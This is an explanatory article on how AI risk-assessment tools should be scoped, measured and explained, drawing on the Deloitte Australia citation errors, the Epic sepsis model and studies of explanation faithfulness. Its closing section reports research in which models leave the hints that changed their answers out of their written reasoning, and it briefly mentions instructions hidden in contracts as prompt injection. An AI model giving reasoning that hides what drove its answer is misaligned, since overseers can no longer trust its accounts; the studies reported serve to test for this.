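# AI tools that assess risk and give advice: what standards they should meet and how their users can test them

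## What AI assessment tools do and why they need checking

An AI assessment tool is an AI system that produces findings, scores or recommendations about something else, which a person uses to inform a judgement. Audit firms use these tools to check company ledgers, legal departments to check contracts, and software companies to check the work of other AI systems. A *finding* is a single claim in the tool's output that a risk or fault is present or absent in a given case. A flag on a contract is a finding, but people tend to forget that the absence of a flag is one too.

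In accounting, for example, a large company's ledger can hold millions of entries a year, far more than an auditor can look at. An AI tool scores each entry by how unusual it is. It would give a high score to a round sum posted to revenue late on the last night of the financial year by a manager who rarely posts anything. The auditor then pulls the invoices behind the top-scoring entries. A high score means only that an entry is unusual, so the auditor still has to determine whether it is fraudulent.

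A tool that reads contracts usually uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write. A company gives the tool a set of supplier agreements and a list of terms to look for, such as unlimited liability or automatic renewal. The tool flags the terms it finds, ideally showing the clause behind each flag, and a lawyer decides whether to renegotiate.

Language models also grade other language models. A company can't read every conversation its customer-service chatbot has, so it gives a second model the transcripts and a marking scheme, which might include whether the chatbot promised a refund that company policy doesn't allow. Staff then read the conversations with low marks. The grader can be wrong too, and if a third model checks it, that model also needs checking.

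Unlike a system that decides on its own, all of these tools need a person to step in before anything happens. A bank's fraud model that blocks a card payment has made a decision. If an analyst instead looks at each payment the model flags and chooses whether to block it, the same model is an assessment tool. The difference lies in how the bank uses the software, and it can become very small. An analyst who approves 400 items an hour has at most nine seconds to judge each one.

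An audit of an AI system, by contrast, examines the system itself. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adopts a definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to the system. COMPAS, for example, assesses people by scoring defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS when it analysed the tool and reported racial bias in it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use this example in *Can AI be Auditable?* and also require an audit to be independent. Diakopoulos is a little less strict about audits from inside a company, but suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be the better word when the product team examines its own system.

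### Provider, operator and relying party

An assessment tool involves three parties. The *provider* trains, serves or sells the tool or the model inside it. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the tool in its own work, such as an audit firm or a bank. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on the findings, usually without access to the tool's internals. Some relying parties work for the operator, like the audit partner who signs off the accounts, and others are outside it, like the investor who reads them.

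The provider, the operator and the relying party know different things about an AI assessment tool. The provider knows how it built the tool and when it last changed it, but rarely learns how a particular finding turned out. The operator handles the cases and can discover that a flag was wrong if it keeps track, but it may well not. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reports that the UK's accountancy regulator warned that the four biggest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits. The relying party often sees only a conclusion in a document and may not know that AI was involved.

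Their interests differ as well. A provider wants to win customers and gains little by publishing its tool's mistakes. An operator bought the tool to save time, and every check reduces that saving. When the tool is wrong, the relying party is left with the bad contract or the misstated accounts. These interests differ even when everyone is honest, though providers and operators do have reputations to protect. Eddie Senatore, a former Deloitte partner, told Accounting Times that accounting is a "credence good", meaning that the buyer can't easily judge its quality, and concluded that reputation is paramount for the firms that sell it. That seems right, but a fault can damage a firm's reputation only if somebody finds it.

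### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended, and the review included comparing the system's code with the law and policy behind it. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based set of programs, hosted by the department, to help analyse the code.

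The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and it was outside her field. Paoli reports that Rudge told the Associated Press that either an AI had made the book up or it was "the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted the press, and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* put questions to Deloitte.

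A journalist's list of errors reached the department the same day, and Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, forwarded it to Deloitte that afternoon (*Urgent response requested*, 2025). The non-existent book appeared on five pages of the report, and a second non-existent book by Crawford appeared on another. The report also cited a law-journal article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a modular software design, although according to the journalist the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

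Deloitte (2025) explained the cause of the errors to the Department of Finance in a letter of 2 September. After finishing the review, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of the court case, and completing and formatting the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In the letter, Deloitte attributed none of the errors to the code-analysis tool that the department had approved.

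The letter also claimed that the department knew the cause. Rishniw replied that it did not, saying that Deloitte staff had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI. By then Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked for a refund of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte repaid it. CFO Dive puts the whole contract at about A$440,000. The corrected report went online in early October with more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes removed, according to the *Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

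In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the September letter that staff had reviewed the output in line with the firm's policies. The *Financial Review*'s *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that by December the partner responsible was leaving, and that the Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year and was still investigating a possible breach of the supplier code. The government has since required suppliers on its main consultancy panels to declare any planned use of AI. The Department of Finance's *Estimates Brief* (2026) records this change without mentioning Deloitte.

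Deloitte maintains that the errors changed none of its findings or recommendations. Rudge, quoted in TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*, disagrees and argues that "You cannot trust the recommendations" when the method behind them is flawed, undisclosed and non-expert. The documents partly support Deloitte, because the known errors come from a writing aid and none of them concerns the analysis of the code. But those errors were ones that outsiders could see, since anyone can check in a library catalogue whether a book exists. Readers of the published report can't check whether the review read the code correctly, because they aren't given the code. The lack of known faults elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence that the rest is sound. Deloitte's own assurance rests on a review that its chief risk officer directed.

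The answer matters to people who have no part in the contract. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the framework's most severe penalties were due to resume in late October 2026 after a suspension of more than two years. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the system's unlawful decisions.

Fortune (2025) covered similar allegations about a Deloitte report prepared for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador at a cost of just under $1.6 million. In October 2026, the state of Western Australia sought money back for an AI-aided Deloitte report on universities, which had wrong sums as well as fake references (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The wrong sums are arguably more serious, since someone may use them to set a budget.

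### A thousand contracts

Most of an assessment tool's errors are less obvious than invented footnotes, which are easy to recognise once someone looks, and finding them takes some counting. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 contracts, 50 of which have a serious problem. It flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
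| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real problems that the tool flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real problems, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. A lawyer who checks the flags will find nothing seriously wrong in about seven out of ten.

Precision is low here even though the tool wrongly flags only one sound contract in ten. Sound contracts outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so the false alarms outnumber the real finds. If 200 of 1,000 contracts were bad, the same tool would flag 160 of the bad ones and 80 of the sound ones, for a precision of 67%. A provider's precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the problem was in the provider's test.

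Plain accuracy, the share of all contracts the tool gets right, is a worse guide. The tool here gets 895 of 1,000 contracts right, or 89.5%, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 95%.

The 865 contracts without a flag still include 10 bad ones. That is about one in 87, compared with one in 20 in the original pile, so an unflagged contract is less likely to be bad but could still be. These 10 are much harder to notice than the 95 false alarms. The operator finds the false alarms, and learns the tool's precision, by following up the flags. It doesn't learn the tool's recall that way, because nobody opens the unflagged contracts until one of them causes trouble. The example assumes that careful lawyers have read all 1,000 contracts and agreed on which 50 are bad, but an operator that did this for every pile would hardly need the tool.

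Even with that work done, a recall figure from 50 bad contracts is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample, using a method whose ranges contain the true value for about 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way. If a tool catches 40 of the 50 contracts, its recall is 80%, and the interval runs from about 67% to 89% (by Wilson's formula, a common choice). A tool that actually misses a third of bad contracts could therefore have produced this result.

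Suppose a company about to buy a business receives only the list of 135 flagged contracts from its law firm. Before relying on the list, the company needs to know whether the provider built the tool for contracts like these, and it should be able to find this in the tool's documented scope. (The Australian department had agreed to AI for analysing code, but Deloitte had not told it about the footnotes.) An explanation should let the company see what in a given contract led to the flag, so that a lawyer can check it. With a record of versions, the company can establish which model, prompts and settings produced the list, and whether the 80% recall measured last spring was for the same version. Stability means that the same contract would get the same finding tomorrow or next year. Openness to override means that if the company's own lawyer thinks a flag is wrong, the lawyer can reject it,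 and the rejection takes effect and is recorded.

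## Documented scope and limits

To check the tool's scope, the company buying the business would probably start with the provider's description, which might read like this:

> Our AI helps legal teams identify key risks across a wide range of commercial contracts with industry-leading accuracy. It supports lawyers and does not replace their judgement.

The company could not observe anything that would show this description to be false. If the tool misses an unlimited liability clause, the provider can reply that the tool only "helps", or that a lawyer should have caught the clause. A *scope statement* is a written account of what the tool is for, which inputs it accepts and where people should not use it. It is testable if someone could run the tool on some contracts and find the statement wrong. The provider could use the results of the thousand-contract test to rewrite its description as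 follows.

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags supplier agreements that give the buyer unlimited liability or renew automatically for more than 12 months. Looks for nothing else. |
| Accepted inputs | Complete agreements with all schedules, as Word files or PDFs with readable text, up to 100 pages. No scans. |
| Population | Agreements between companies, under English law, signed since 2015. |
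| Language and sector | English; manufacturing and retail. No tests yet on construction or finance. |
| Known weak spots | Terms that sit in a schedule instead of the main text: the tool caught 5 of 12. |
| Error rates | Recall 80% (40 of 50) and precision 30% (40 of 135), counted per agreement, on 1,000 agreements that lawyers had read in full. |
| Cases outside the scope | The tool returns "not assessed" and the reason, never "no flag". |

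A single case can refute some of these rows. If the company feeds in a French contract and gets "no flag" back, the last row is false. To test the error rates, the company would need a few dozen bad contracts of its own that fit the description. If the tool caught 25 out of 50, the 80% would at best be true of the provider's contracts.

The row on weak spots affects how to interpret the recall figure. If the tool caught 5 of the 12 bad contracts with the term in a schedule, it caught 35 of the other 38, so its recall was 42% when the term was in a schedule and 92% otherwise. Twelve contracts are too few for a precise figure (the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 68%), but a buyer whose suppliers put everything in schedules would still want to know about this weakness.

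The "not assessed" result matters because, without it, a reader could take the lack of flags on an unreadable scanned contract to mean that the contract is fine. However, a provider can improve its error rates by declaring hard cases out of scope, and a tool that is excellent on half the contracts may be less useful than one that is decent on all of them. The operator should therefore also count how many of its own contracts come back as "not assessed".

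### Misuse, false claims and overreading

When a finding proves wrong, a scope statement helps people work out who has to fix what. If an operator runs a German lease through the contract tool, which is outside the tool's scope, the fault is mostly the operator's, although the provider shares it if the tool reported no problems.

Suppose a provider documents 80% recall on a certain kind of English supplier agreement. If an operator uses the tool only on those agreements and it catches half of the bad ones, the claim is wrong and the provider needs to correct it. A single missed contract doesn't show that the claim is wrong, because a tool with 80% recall misses about one bad contract in five.

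The relying party sometimes reads too much into a finding even when the operator uses the tool properly and the provider's figures are right. The company might tell its board that the 865 unflagged contracts "have no serious problems", but the tool looked for only two kinds of term, and 10 of those contracts contain one that it missed. More careful wording might prevent this kind of mistake, though more accurate software wouldn't. "No unlimited liability or long automatic renewal found" is harder to misread than a green tick.

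### Model cards

The best-known documentation format is the *model card*, a short document that developers publish with a machine-learning model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card has nine sections. Under "intended use", the developer lists the intended purposes and users, as well as out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones. Another section lists factors that could affect performance, such as demographic groups or the instrument that recorded the data. The developer then reports results separately for each factor, which would reveal a weakness like the one with schedules. Before model cards, people mainly compared models by their performance on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022).

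*Building Trust* (2024) objects that "intended use" covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. It also proposes a separate scope field for known problems that the producer can't or won't fix. In one of its examples, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input text) are out of scope for a language model without protections. That may be reasonable for a bare model, but it would be a serious gap in a contract tool, because the other side often drafts the contract and could hide an instruction in it. A scope field gives buyers useful information, but providers could also use it to disclaim responsibility for problems that are hard to fix.

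In January 2025, the US began requiring a kind of model card for some health software. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified electronic health records. Developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, including its intended population, known limits and how they had validated it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

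The duty ends on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. This seems right, because a validation report is more useful to the committee that chose the tool than to a doctor on a night shift. Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get them.

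### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis alerts were among the tools that needed these cards, and the history of one alert shows how much can depend on a definition. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

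Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan carried out an external validation of the model, testing it on their own patients independently of its developer. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared the scores with who later developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

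At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

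Epic's figure may have been accurate for what Epic measured, in which case the problem was largely that hospitals overread it as a promise of early warning. They could hardly have read it any other way, since a sepsis alert is meant to find patients whom doctors haven't noticed yet. A scope statement therefore has to define what the tool detects in terms that match the reason people buy it.

Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold and that each hospital needs to set its own. This is a fair point about precision, but the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have caught even fewer cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Results also varied a lot between hospitals.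 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim held up this time, at least for hospitals that tune the model first, as all four had.

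Precision was still low. With the threshold set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a much larger or smaller share of cases.

The second version also has a documented limit. In the first hour of care, it gives no reliable score without blood count results. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without those results, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases depending on the site. This is a sensible way to measure the model within its scope, but a hospital also needs to know what share of all sepsis cases the model catches. At Michigan, where 30% of cases were excluded, a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about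 42% of the total.

It also needs to know what the researchers counted. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% of the individual high scores came within the four hours before it began. A provider could truthfully publish either figure as its precision. (For the contract tool, the same question is whether it counts contracts or clauses.)

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 were still using the first.

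### What six audit firms wrote down

Hospitals have researchers who publish this kind of test, but audit firms mostly test their tools in private. Much of what outsiders know about their track records comes from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) examines how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve tools for use in audits and manage them after approval.

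The FRC asked the firms for information and evidence in April 2024, reviewed the replies and met each firm over the summer, and gave them feedback in the autumn. It also inspected their policies and templates and looked at a small sample of tools. The review came out in June 2025, but it describes the firms as they were in the second quarter of 2024, more than two and a half years ago. It covers automated tools in general, only some of which used AI, for instance to find unusual entries in a ledger. The firms had generative AI only in aids such as chatbots, which the review did not define as audit tools.

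All six firms had a process for certifying tools and tested whether tools worked as intended. But some had no formal written policy, and some had never put certain older tools through the process. Most firms recorded how a tool was meant to be used and what data it needed. Only two recorded its limits, or restrictions on its use, in their certification templates.

The other four said they told users about limits through training and guidance where relevant. That could work for a popular tool, but the firms typically offered formal training only for global tools that many audits would use. Also, if the limits aren't in the template, the people who approve the tool may do so without ever comparing the limits with the tests.

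None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. This is probably the finding behind the warning that Paoli reported, although it covers only six firms and includes tools without AI. A firm in this position may know how a tool did in testing, but it can't say how often the tool is wrong in real audits.

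Firms normally recertified a tool (repeated its approval process) only when it changed. Identifying changes that required recertification was mostly informal and depended on the tool's owner, the person responsible for it. Two firms required owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One firm required all its tools to be recertified at least every three years, which the FRC welcomed as a safeguard for tools that rarely change. Such tools can still become outdated as the audited companies and the firm's own methods change.

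The FRC presented these points as observations, not requirements. The firms acknowledged that AI brought risks their processes might miss and said they planned to add AI-specific steps. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible and, alongside the review, published guidance on documenting AI tools. Practice may well have improved since.

### Models with no fixed scope

All of this assumes a tool built for one job. People use ChatGPT to write code, translate letters and check contracts, and its provider couldn't list every purpose and population. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the guidance for model cards is older than today's general-purpose models and centres on traditional machine learning. One objection is that a scope statement for a general-purpose model would be either endless or too vague to be useful.

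A scope statement only has to cover the tool that a relying party uses, not the whole model behind it. Such a tool might be a language model with a fixed prompt, a list of terms to find and a filter on the files it accepts. It has a purpose and a population of files it is meant for, and lawyers can test it on 1,000 contracts and count its errors. For its Australian report, Deloitte used ChatGPT both to analyse code and to tidy up citations, and no general fact about ChatGPT could have settled whether both uses were acceptable. A scope statement for the code tool would at least have shown that nobody had approved using it for citations.

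*EvalCards* proposes separating a model's test results from the properties of the service around it, which makes sense for someone comparing models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would link published results to logs of how each test ran and to information about the benchmark. Both could help a provider choose a model for its contract tool. But the company buying a business relies on findings from the whole service, and a high benchmark score for the model alone is weak evidence of the service's recall on supplier agreements.

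A tool can be certified for one use only if the operator restricts it to that use. If a tool is meant for English supplier agreements but staff have an open chat window, someone will eventually paste in a German lease, and the model will probably answer just as fluently. The operator therefore has to build in the limit, for example with a check that rejects other languages, and test it on cases just outside the scope. If the operator wants a general assistant without such a limit, there is no defined tool to certify, and someone has to check each answer that matters.

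Certifying every use separately could also become expensive. A large firm might have hundreds of uses, and few would justify having lawyers read 1,000 contracts. Audit firms already have this problem with routines a team writes for a single audit. Most of the six firms in the FRC's review had the team record the routine's data, settings and logic in a template kept on the audit file, although some templates left it unclear whether this was compulsory. A short form like that is probably enough for a calculation the team can redo by hand, but it isn't enough for a tool that sorts a thousand contracts when nobody plans to open the unflagged ones.

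## What it means for a finding to be explainable

A scope statement describes a tool in general, but the company buying the business will also want to know why the tool flagged each of the 135 contracts. Suppose one is an agreement with a packaging supplier, flagged for unlimited liability. The company could get four different answers, all of which people call explanations.

| Kind of explanation | For the packaging agreement | Who needs it most |
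|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how the model works inside | The calculations that turn the text into a flag | The provider's engineers, who have to fix faults |
| Drivers: which inputs led to this finding | The tool reacted to the words "without limit" in clause 14 | The operator's staff, who have to judge whether the tool will work on the next contract |
| Evidence: what in the file supports the finding | Clause 14 puts no cap on the buyer's liability | The lawyer and the company, who act on the finding |
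| Counterfactual: what would have to differ for the finding to change | With a cap of £1 million in clause 14, there would be no flag | The supplier, or anyone else the finding is about |

The factors that drive a tool's finding can differ from the evidence that supports it. The tool might have flagged the agreement because the same supplier's letterhead appeared on many bad contracts in its training data, and clause 14 could still be as bad as the flag suggests. A lawyer who reads clause 14 has a sound reason to renegotiate, whatever caused the flag. But the tool may miss the same clause under another letterhead, which is a problem for its operator.

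For a contract tool, evidence is usually the most useful of the four, since a lawyer can check a clause in a minute. But some findings have no such evidence. No single clause proves that a contract is sound, so for the 865 unflagged contracts the tool can at most list what it read and which terms it looked for. A sepsis score combines many weak signs, so a doctor can't confirm it by checking any one of them. In such cases the relying party has to use drivers or counterfactuals, which are much harder to check.

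### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The best-known way to measure how much each feature of a case contributes to an AI tool's score comes from game theory. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, trace it to Lloyd Shapley, who introduced a measure of each player's contribution to a game in 1951. The method treats the features as the players and the score as their joint result.

Suppose the ledger tool gives an entry a score of 10 if it is neither late nor a round amount, 30 if it is only late, 20 if it is only round, and 60 if it is both. How much of the 60 comes from lateness depends on which feature you add first. Adding lateness first raises the score from 10 to 30, a gain of 20. Adding it after roundness raises the score from 20 to 60, a gain of 40. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average gain over all possible orders, which for lateness is 30. For roundness the gains are 10 and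 30, so its Shapley value is 20. The two Shapley values and the starting score of 10 add up to 60.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the tool has only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is how much the score changes when i is added to S. With two features, the first bracket is always one half.

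The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, so 20 features would need more than a million scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which became popular around 2017, therefore often estimates the values. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the tool on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the feature weights as the explanation. LIME generates the copies at random, so a second run can give different weights.

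If an entry marked "late posting: 30" turned out not to be late, its score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20, and not by the 30 an auditor might expect. This is because lateness and roundness reinforce each other, and the Shapley values split that joint effect evenly between them. Another tool could score 10 for an entry with neither feature, 40 for late only, 30 for round only and 60 for both. It would produce the same contributions, 30 and 20, although its features don't interact. If both tools flag everything above 35, an entry that is late but not round is flagged by the second tool, which scores it 40, but not by the first, which scores it 30. An auditor therefore can't work out from the contributions alone what would have to differ for the finding to change.

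The contributions also depend on how the software leaves a feature out. Every ledger entry has a posting time, so to leave the time out, the software has to substitute something else, such as the times of other entries, and different substitutes can give different contributions. The contributions describe only the tool, so thirty points for lateness is not evidence that late entries are often fraudulent.

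In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, criticised governments and international bodies for promoting SHAP and LIME. For its report, Kaye and Dixon reviewed AI governance tools, meaning guides, questionnaires and software for managing the risks of AI. Six tools from national governments mentioned SHAP or LIME, and 12 items in one international organisation's catalogue recommended at least one of the two. More than 38% of the tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic.

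Their main objection was that SHAP and LIME approximate a complex model with a simpler one and can mislead people about the individual case. They also cited a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately say what the values meant. The 38% is a weak figure, since it counts mere mentions and includes fairness measures. But the worry about misreading seems right, and more precise software wouldn't prevent misreading, because the contributions of 30 and 20 are exact and still easy to misread.

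### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the finding. Readers can judge whether an explanation sounds convincing, but checking whether it is faithful usually requires changing the input and running the tool again. This check is more important with language models because they write fluent reasons for anything on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these reasons are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and warns against relying on a single run because the reasons can vary between runs.

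The simplest test is to remove the feature that the explanation cites. If the ledger tool's explanation is that an entry was posted late, the tester gives the entry an ordinary posting time, changes nothing else and reruns the tool. In the example above, the score falls from 60 to 20, which supports the explanation. If it stayed near 60, lateness probably wasn't the reason, unless another field (say, a code for the night shift) carries the same information. The tester should also change a field that the explanation doesn't mention. If the score falls just as far, the tool may be reacting to any change.

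A tester can also change the feature so that the finding should reverse. For the packaging agreement, the tester could write a £1 million cap into clause 14 and see whether the flag goes away. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried something similar on six open models. The models chose between candidates and named a fact they said was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence stating that kind of fact and asked again. This changed the choice clearly more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did in only one of the experiment's three parts. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong from the start, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A relying party can catch that kind of error without rerunning the tool. For example, if a tool reports that a contract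 has no liability cap, a lawyer can check the contract for one.

Models can propose the alteration themselves, with mixed success. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited text. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. Having the models pick out the key evidence first made their explanations more convincing but less faithful, because the edits came closer to human judgements of what mattered but changed the models' answers less often.

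When a tool cites a passage, the tester has to check that the passage exists and that it supports the claim. The Deloitte report in Australia cited material that did not exist. Automated checks can miss this kind of error. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that common citation benchmarks assume the cited source exists. If a tool cites clause 14 of a contract, a lawyer can do both checks by reading that clause.

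A passage that passes both checks is good evidence for the finding, but the tool may not have used it to reach that finding. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. A model may answer from what it memorised in training and then attach a passage that happens to fit.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the passages they retrieved. They took a fact that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact was answering from memory. Six fairly small models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could test. The rate depends on the size of the change. For one model,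 it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The four larger models cited a passage for at least 89% of the claims they made from memory.

An automated check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at spotting these cases. This was partly due to a weakness in the checker, because the altered passages contradicted the claims and a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, though, the passage agrees with the remembered answer, so nobody could tell by reading it that the answer came from memory. If a supplier has quietly changed a standard clause, a contract tool might report the usual wording from memory and cite the changed clause for it, so it is still worth reading the clause itself.

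Superficial wording can also affect which source a model cites. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a case in which a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again, the model cited the plot summary instead. The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set. The citation is therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from, although the original answer may still have come from the Ledger article.

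Their study also shows why tests like this need controls. In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, and the model cited the doctored passage 79% to 90% of the time. That rate would look terrible without the control, in which nothing was planted and the rate was 100%.

### What models leave out of their stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this reasoning were faithful, meaning that it showed how the model reached its answer, it would explain every finding with little extra work. To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced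 it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a well-known version of this experiment with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. These models switched their answers to follow a hint 10,276 times, and the share of those answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

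DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's suggested explanations are more explicit hints, more generous judging and a possible change in the model between the two studies. Judging the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. An operator therefore can't apply a rate from one of these studies to its own tool.

Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know, but the keywords could also be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a relying party who sees only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

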